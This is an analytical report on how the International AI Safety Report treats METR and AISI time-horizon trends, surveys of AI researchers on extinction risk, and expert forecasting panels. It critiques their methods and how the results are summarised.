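The small number of long tasks is a bigger weakness. *how to game the metr plot*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems and lengthen its horizon, perhaps without meaning to. One reply accepted that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but argued that the case for exponential growth also rested on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. Kwa and colleagues checked one such dataset, an independent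 set of programming problems, and found a doubling time of only about 70 days. They thought this was probably too short, because the time estimates supplied with the easiest problems were too low.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress, though they did not dispute that the growth has been exponential. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI at a steady rate each time its length doubles. Using results from 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily above and below that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The International Report's projection starts at 30 minutes, so it covers the range where difficulty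 rises faster. The leading models' 50% horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, yet METR's estimates since then show faster growth.

An 80% horizon is also easy to misread, because it describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, not its success rate on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent. A ministry that uses an agent for one kind of task may therefore find that it almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

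Tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that the 80% horizon depends on whether the analyst means a task of typical difficulty or one picked at random. Random picks include some very hard tasks, which lower the success rate and so shorten the 80% horizon. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. The 50% horizon is much less affected. Bengio and colleagues had a good reason to choose the 80% horizon, since it is closer to what employers need, but it is less certain than the 50% horizon.

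The curve can't show how agents fail during a task, either. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might run the same risk of failure in each minute's worth of human work (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR measured a quarter to a sixth. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proved that the curve can't support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because the long tasks that agents finish tend to be the easier ones. Which explanation is right matters to a company deciding when a person should check an agent's work. Repeated runs help, but Zhao argues that researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

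The criticism that matters most for projections to 2030 is about the shape of the trend. In the same reanalysis that questioned the 80% figures, four growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well but led to different projections. For example, the 95% range for reaching a horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with one kind of faster-than-exponential growth. METR replies to such objections that it tried straight-line growth and hyperbolic growth (which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a fixed date), and found that an exponential fitted much better. But that test used models released up to March 2025, and it didn't include all the curves in the reanalysis.

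Time horizons could also grow more slowly if growth in compute slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of time horizons as proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if annual growth in compute fell from fivefold to threefold, time horizons that were doubling every seven months would double about every ten. The model assumes that AI can't speed up AI research enough to make up for the missing compute, which many people at the leading laboratories would now dispute.

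### METR's estimates through 2026

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks mainly by adding more. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The new suite left the long-run doubling time at 196 days but shortened the recent one by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, but METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Projections from the chart can therefore shift substantially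 with a reasonable change of test tasks.

Models soon became too capable for this suite to measure reliably as well. METR's January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes at 50% success, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the model was completing nearly every task in the suite. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

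On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news summary that credits The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That pace is consistent with METR's January figures, since going from 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at that rate. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the roughly two hours that METR reported for o3 in 2025.

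METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's own staff might use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reported that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

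Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI's time horizons are much shorter in everyday work than on METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Based on METR's chart, Naam would have expected them to be 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

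The comparison is only approximate. METR had not measured the longer horizons, which came from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. Employees also give agents vague or even impossible tasks, which METR tries to keep out of its suite. Still, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and other evidence points the same way. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

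A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so by itself it would only delay the projected dates by about 18 months at the latest pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, agents at work will fall further behind agents in tests every year, and projections like the International Report's will be too early by a growing margin. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will continue, but the next edition needs this kind of measurement most.

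### The UK institute's cyber trend

AISI has applied METR's approach to the skills needed for cyberattacks. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, for example by working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task each model completes 80% of the time and fitted an exponential curve to the results for the best models at each date.

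AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and says the limit understates what they can do. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

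Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a new, faster trend.

AISI had good reasons to hold back. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To estimate a model's 80% horizon, researchers need tasks that it sometimes fails. If it never fails, they know that the horizon is long but have almost no evidence of how long. AISI therefore warned that the upper-bound error bars for both models were very large. The upper bound here is the top of the statistical range, not a limit on what the models can do. AISI expects the token limit to make its estimates too low, but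 without the limit the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate horizons at all.

The trend also rests on few models and, for the longest tasks, on few measurements of how long humans take. AISI checked how much the trend depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn. Without Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model affects the result much, but the check gives little idea of how far the figure can move from one estimate to the next. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months, well outside that range.

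METR's results offer some independent support, since METR and AISI use different tasks. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. But the two groups test many of the same models, so an unusually strong model will raise both trends.

AISI was more cautious with its own cyber curve than with METR's. It had extended METR's trend to month-long tasks by 2030, but it described the cyber curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and did not say when AI would reach any particular level of skill. It still told UK organisations to invest in basic security now. That advice holds whether the doubling time is four months or eight, because few organisations could rebuild their defences in either period.

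AISI tests models on longer attacks, rather than short, separate tasks, using simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Both networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them, so these results are weak evidence of how models would perform against well-protected targets. Two ranges are also too few to estimate a time horizon, so AISI is building more, some with active defences.

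## What weight do the reports give to surveys of AI researchers?

Several large surveys have recorded what AI researchers expect, but the International Report uses them sparingly. In the February 2026 edition's section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys, both to support a single sentence saying that experts disagree about how likely and how severe loss-of-control scenarios are. They include none of the probabilities that the researchers gave. In the larger survey, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

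### The survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger survey, which ran in October 2023. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. That was around 20,000 people, according to the *FAQ* published in reply to critics by AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace leads the survey. The team offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people (15%) took part.

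Two of the questions were about when AI would match people at everything. One defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and read off the year when the average reached 50%.

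| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The researchers asked nearly everyone how likely the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

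| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because some people gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% on the general question about AI advances.

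### How much the wording matters

The dates depend heavily on how the question is framed. Half the respondents were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated how likely the milestone was by each one. The other half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years each would take. For machines that can do every task, respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away (2057), while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away (2040). The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

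The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger, at 69 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents put the two milestones so far apart, since it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after several questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off.

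Answers about extinction look inconsistent too. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. But the median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the general one. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each question went to different people, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar.

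The two questions drew similar answers, even though the median was 5% on the general one and 10% on the narrower one. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% on the general question and 51% on the narrower one. Few people chose a number between 5% and 10%, so moving that share past half was enough to double the median. Wording therefore hardly changed the probabilities of catastrophe, although it moved the dates by decades. The 5% figure is a fairly stable description of what respondents thought, though they could all be wrong in the same direction.

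Different wording might have changed the risk figures much more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers react the same way, many who answered 5% could believe the probability is far lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and wants to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than the rest did, whereas you'd expect them to give lower numbers if the 5% came from carelessness.

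### Thirteen years' difference in fourteen months

The expected date for machines that can do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Respondents to the 2022 survey thought there was an even chance of such machines within 37 years, and respondents in 2023 thought there was an even chance within 24. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but this probably doesn't explain the change, since respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

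It was reasonable for respondents to change their minds after a year like that, but they revised their expectations for specific tasks much less. The researchers asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. A modest change in respondents' near-term expectations seems to have accompanied a very large change in their long-term ones, which suggests that few of them had firm views about the distant future.

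Researchers' views on the worst outcomes changed less. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run effect was 5% in all three surveys, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023.

The dates researchers gave in 2023 reflect their opinions before most of the progress described in the previous section. Their answers were 28 months old when the 2026 edition of the International Report came out. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but it still described the results as "coming soon" in its reply to critics.

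### The 85% who did not reply

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. But 85% of the people invited did not take part, and their views could in principle change this result greatly. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share among everyone invited would be about 9%.

Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40% to 60%. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are probably much more worried than the average AI researcher, although the wording and the date also differed.

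AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. It adds that about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Most persuasively, it points out that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists can't have produced that figure.

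The researchers also checked who had replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People whose first degree was from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. They expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher risk figures, so their lower participation would make the survey's results too reassuring.

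Other critics distrust the organisers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about their links to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing risks from AI. Two funders associated with the movement, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the work. Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. AI Impacts says that it could easily find money for such surveys and had little reason to please anyone. It also says that much of the money went to respondents, which should reduce bias.

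AI Impacts accepts that these checks don't rule out some bias. But only a very large bias would bring the median close to zero, and the checks make that unlikely.

### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), the second survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. "P(doom)" is the informal name for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The paper started from the opposite views of two well-known AI researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

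Field found that many experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. They may underestimate the risk because they haven't encountered the arguments, or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about AI safety. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. The larger survey suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain concern, since even people who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%.

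The International Report (Bengio et al.) instead says that experts disagree about the risk because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. This list is sensible, but a minister would probably also want to know that, in one of the two surveys cited, respondents who were unfamiliar with the field tended to be less concerned.

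A newer and larger survey is often taken to contradict the one by Grace and colleagues. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) explains that a team at University College London (UCL) polled AI researchers in the summer of 2024 about their values, their hopes for AI and the role of the public. The survey received 4,260 responses and came before reasoning models, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam wrote on behalf of the team that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat.

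AI Impacts has criticised the UCL survey's methods. It says that the response rate was 4%, that outsiders can't check how the team chose whom to invite, and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, so it isn't neutral, but a response rate of 4% leaves more room for bias than one of 15%.

The two surveys may not conflict much, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about fake videos. When Grace and colleagues asked which of 11 possible problems deserved concern over the next 30 years, false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. AI Impacts also says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. A report that relied on only one of these surveys could misrepresent researchers as either frightened or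 relaxed.

### Disagreement in three editions

The International Report has described opinion about loss of control in words rather than numbers since it began. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) called the likelihood of extreme failures of control highly contentious. As evidence of concern, it cited a statement signed by several hundred AI researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it noted that the statement didn't mention loss of control. Signatures are weaker evidence than a survey because nobody knows how many researchers saw the statement and decided not to sign.

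The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* sorted experts into three groups in its summary of views on loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 summary no longer has a separate group for experts who consider loss of control likely. It divides experts into those who find such scenarios implausible and those who find them likely enough to merit attention.

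The writers may only have wanted a shorter sentence, or they may have thought opinion had changed. Without numbers, a reader can't tell which. A reader also can't tell how big any of the groups is, so "some experts" could mean half the field or a handful of professors.

Describing experts as two camps also fits the survey data badly. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Much of the uncertainty is within each person, which is lost when a report says that some experts believe one thing and others believe another.

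### What "most experts agree" means

Bengio and colleagues treat agreement similarly. A table in their chapter on current capabilities lists, without citing a survey, what "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can and can't do. The first list includes conversing fluently in many languages and writing code for narrow, well-defined tasks. The second includes independently carrying out projects that take several days and doing useful household work with robots.

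"Most experts agree" is probably the writers' judgement here rather than the result of a count, though the advisory panel and other reviewers had the chance to correct it. That process is decent evidence, since a claim that most reviewers thought false would probably have been corrected. Experts can also agree more easily on what AI can do now than on what it will do later. For several items, the text around the table gives test results, which are better evidence than expert agreement.

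Nobody can check whether a majority holds this view or tell when it no longer does. By November 2026, METR's tests suggested that leading agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, so the claim about projects of several days may no longer hold. With a dated survey, readers could at least see how old the opinion was.

Other documents also repeat statements of this kind. The January 2025 edition said there was "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) then quoted that sentence as its evidence on expert opinion. The claim was probably right at the time, but repeating it in a second document doesn't show that any more experts agreed.

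### Whether to print the numbers

In the section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they left out the survey's probabilities, but there are good reasons to be wary of them. The respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and Grace and colleagues themselves say such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The survey questions also don't match the section's subject. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. That could happen without extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the survey's 10% doesn't estimate how likely loss of control is.

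People also tend to drop the caveats when they repeat survey figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers estimate a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, but the question also covered severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts warned against describing the result as extinction risk alone, because it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. If an official report printed a figure, newspapers would probably simplify it in the same way.

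Despite these problems, Bengio and colleagues do report other people's estimates. Their chapter on 2030 gives the chance that AI progress will speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. They describe the source as a pilot study but don't give its size. It appears to be one that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, with eight experts and ten superforecasters. These people had more practice at forecasting than the typical AI researcher, which is a reason to value their answers, but it is still odd to include medians from 18 people in one chapter and leave out those from 2,778 researchers in another.

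The survey suggests that the typical researcher, at least among those who replied, gives a small but real probability to a catastrophe. If a report leaves out the numbers and says only that "experts disagree", a reader could instead think that nearly everyone in the field dismisses the risk and a few people are terrified. AI Impacts argues that the finding matters even if the estimates are poor forecasts, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried. It recommends treating the figures as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis, and not acting on the exact numbers.

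Printing the risk figures with their limits would be better. Bengio and colleagues could have written that in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those invited, median estimates of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment ranged from 5% to 10%, and that individual answers varied widely. That single sentence would show officials how widespread the concern was without presenting 5% as a measurement of the risk. The case for printing the dates is much weaker. A report that gave 2047 would have to explain why a similar question produced 2116, and why both estimates had recently moved by more than a decade.

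## How did forecasting panels and platforms enter official reports?

The February 2026 edition of the International Report leaves out the probabilities from the large survey of AI researchers but prints forecasts from two smaller groups, a standing panel of several hundred experts that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited in 2025 and 18 people in a pilot study. Bengio and colleagues said they drew on the institute's research to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes, but they mostly printed single numbers.

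### How a panel differs from a survey

Panel organisers try to write questions that someone can settle on a known date. People may never agree on the answer to a survey question such as when machines will be able to do every task, because they can argue about what counts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked for the highest score any AI model would have achieved on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. The answer comes from Epoch AI, which runs the test. If Epoch AI stops publishing credible scores, the panel's organisers settle the question with help from at least three outside experts. They can also adjust the score if a model has trained on the problems.

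Panellists say how unsure they are, too. For most quantities they give three numbers: a 25th percentile (they see one chance in four that the result will be lower), a median and a 75th percentile. The organisers score each number with a rule that penalises misses unequally:

penalty = q × (result − forecast), if the result is higher than the forecast

penalty = (1 − q) × (forecast − result), if the result is lower

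Here q is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the percentile. Suppose a panellist's 25th percentile for FrontierMath is 40%. The penalty is 2.5 points if the result is 50% and 7.5 points if it is 30%. Raising the forecast by one percentage point would increase the penalty by 0.75 if the result is lower and reduce it by 0.25 if it is higher. These effects cancel out on average only if the panellist sees a one-in-four chance of a lower result, so honest answers get the best expected score. Experts earn about $167 per survey and can also win prizes for accuracy.

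The panel also answers new questions roughly every month for at least three years, and answers old ones again from the second year. The organisers can therefore see whether the same people have changed their minds, which they couldn't do with a one-off survey.

Writing good questions is still difficult. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in school lessons because panellists read it in opposite ways. Another described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, since someone who sees a 23% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't expect 23% of people to say afterwards that it rained. Readers objected, and comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research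 Institute's launch post for the panel, thank the institute for revising its report. Bengio and colleagues did not use the figure in their chapter on 2030.

### Who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and its organisers published the first results that November. By then, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The organisers looked for people officials would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading models and think-tank staff. For comparison, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

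Of the 4,013 experts on the LEAP organisers' lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey, compared with 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Others joined on the recommendation of someone already invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. The main results barely changed when Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups. This is reassuring about the characteristics they measured, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much someone enjoys forecasting.

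The headline figure for each question is the weighted median of the experts' own medians. To show the full uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's three numbers and mix the curves into one pooled distribution. They then divide its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' average forecasts

Across the first three surveys, the first part made up 49% of the total variance and the second 51%. A report that shows only how far apart the experts' medians are would leave out the roughly half of the variance that comes from each expert's own uncertainty. The extremes of the pooled distribution are less reliable than the middle, because panellists give no numbers below their 25th percentile or above their 75th.

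Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same tendency in the panel's fourth survey. For example, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 86.

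In June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports these answers to a question about METR's time horizons. All three dates may be too late. By November, METR's tests suggested that leading agents could finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that is the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would put their 80% horizon at roughly seven to ten hours.

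Superforecasters earned that name mostly by forecasting geopolitical questions, and their skill may not carry over fully to AI. Murphy and colleagues note that in a 2022 survey, before ChatGPT, about 80 superforecasters and a small group of experts all significantly underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025. The experts expected more progress than most of the superforecasters did.

### Three panel forecasts in the International Report

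Bengio and colleagues used the institute's expert forecasts for three subjects: mathematics, electricity and autonomous vehicles.

| Forecast | In the International Report | Median expert on the panel | Middle half of experts' medians | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2027 | 55% | 55% | 41% to 70% | Similar to experts |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 75% | 60% to 90% | Similar to experts |
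| Share of US electricity used for AI in 2030 | 7.4% | 7% | 5% to 10% | 6% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles in 2030 | "Limited" deployment, with no figure | 20% | 10% to 40% | 8% |

The FrontierMath medians match the panel's, but Bengio and colleagues describe the problems as undergraduate-level. Only about a quarter are near that level, and those are as hard as problems for top undergraduates or olympiad contestants. Half need serious graduate-level knowledge, and the remaining quarter need a specialist. Bengio and colleagues describe these tiers correctly in a technical supplement to the same chapter, but an official who reads only the main text will think the experts predicted something much less impressive than they did.

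A quarter of the experts had a median forecast of 60% or less for 2030, while 23% expected AI to score at least 90%, at which point the test would barely distinguish between strong models. The typical expert was also unsure of their own forecast, with a 25th percentile of about 52% and a 75th percentile of 93%. The 75% figure alone doesn't show either kind of spread, even though low and high scores would have very different implications for a ministry that funds mathematical research.

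For electricity, Murphy and colleagues round the forecast share from 7.4% to 7%, compared with an estimated 1% in 2024. The decimal would suggest more precision than the forecast has, since the middle half of experts' medians spans five percentage points. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the share would exceed 12%. Grid planners need that upper figure more than the median, because building too little capacity for a possible surge can be costly.

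The forecast for autonomous vehicles lost the most information when it was summarized as "limited". Murphy and colleagues put these vehicles' share of American ride-hailing trips at 0.27% in late 2024, so the median expert's forecast of 20% is a 74-fold increase in six years. The word "limited" is defensible because ride-hailing is a small part of all driving, but a city transport department would probably not guess from it that experts expected one ride-hailing trip in five to have no driver. Superforecasters expected less than half that share, one of the larger gaps between the two groups.

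Bengio and colleagues also give only one side's reasons. The barriers they list are cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation, which resemble the arguments of panellists with low forecasts. Panellists with high forecasts pointed out that Waymo, a robotaxi company, was more than doubling its service every year, and that more driving would produce more data to improve the service.

Panel forecasts partly depend on the other evidence in the International Report. Many panellists based their electricity forecasts on published projections from consultancies and other institutions, and several cited METR's time horizons when explaining how fast they expected AI to progress. If the METR trend is wrong, some of the panel's forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. When a trend and an expert forecast agree, they therefore provide somewhat less evidence than two independent sources would.

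### The METR pilot study

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) collected forecasts from eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The International Report gives their median forecasts for a sharp speed-up in AI progress, which were 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

The main question was about effective compute, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The growth in effective compute from an old model to a new one is how many times more compute developers would have needed to match the new model using the old model's algorithms. If the new model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large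 a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress at least three times as fast.

METR also asked how the answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%.

Bengio and colleagues reported that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% in this case, but only the superforecasters' estimates did. Taken literally, their sentence means that the experts became less worried, going from 20% to 18%, after learning that AI had overtaken human researchers. It also obscures METR's most useful finding, that this one piece of evidence would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. METR found that success on day-long research tasks would not do the same, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

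The answers also suggest that the typical superforecaster was far from sure AI would reach the month-long milestone in time. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI reaches the milestone, can't consistently give the milestone more than a 44% chance (8 divided by 18), because the overall chance of acceleration would then be above 8%. Group medians don't have to be consistent in this way, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

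The chapter on 2030 leaves out a much larger disagreement. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when participants assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. Many experts thought a threefold speed-up implied AI with general human abilities, which would then transform the economy. Superforecasters were split on that, and they doubted that even such AI would quickly overcome physical barriers and human intervention.

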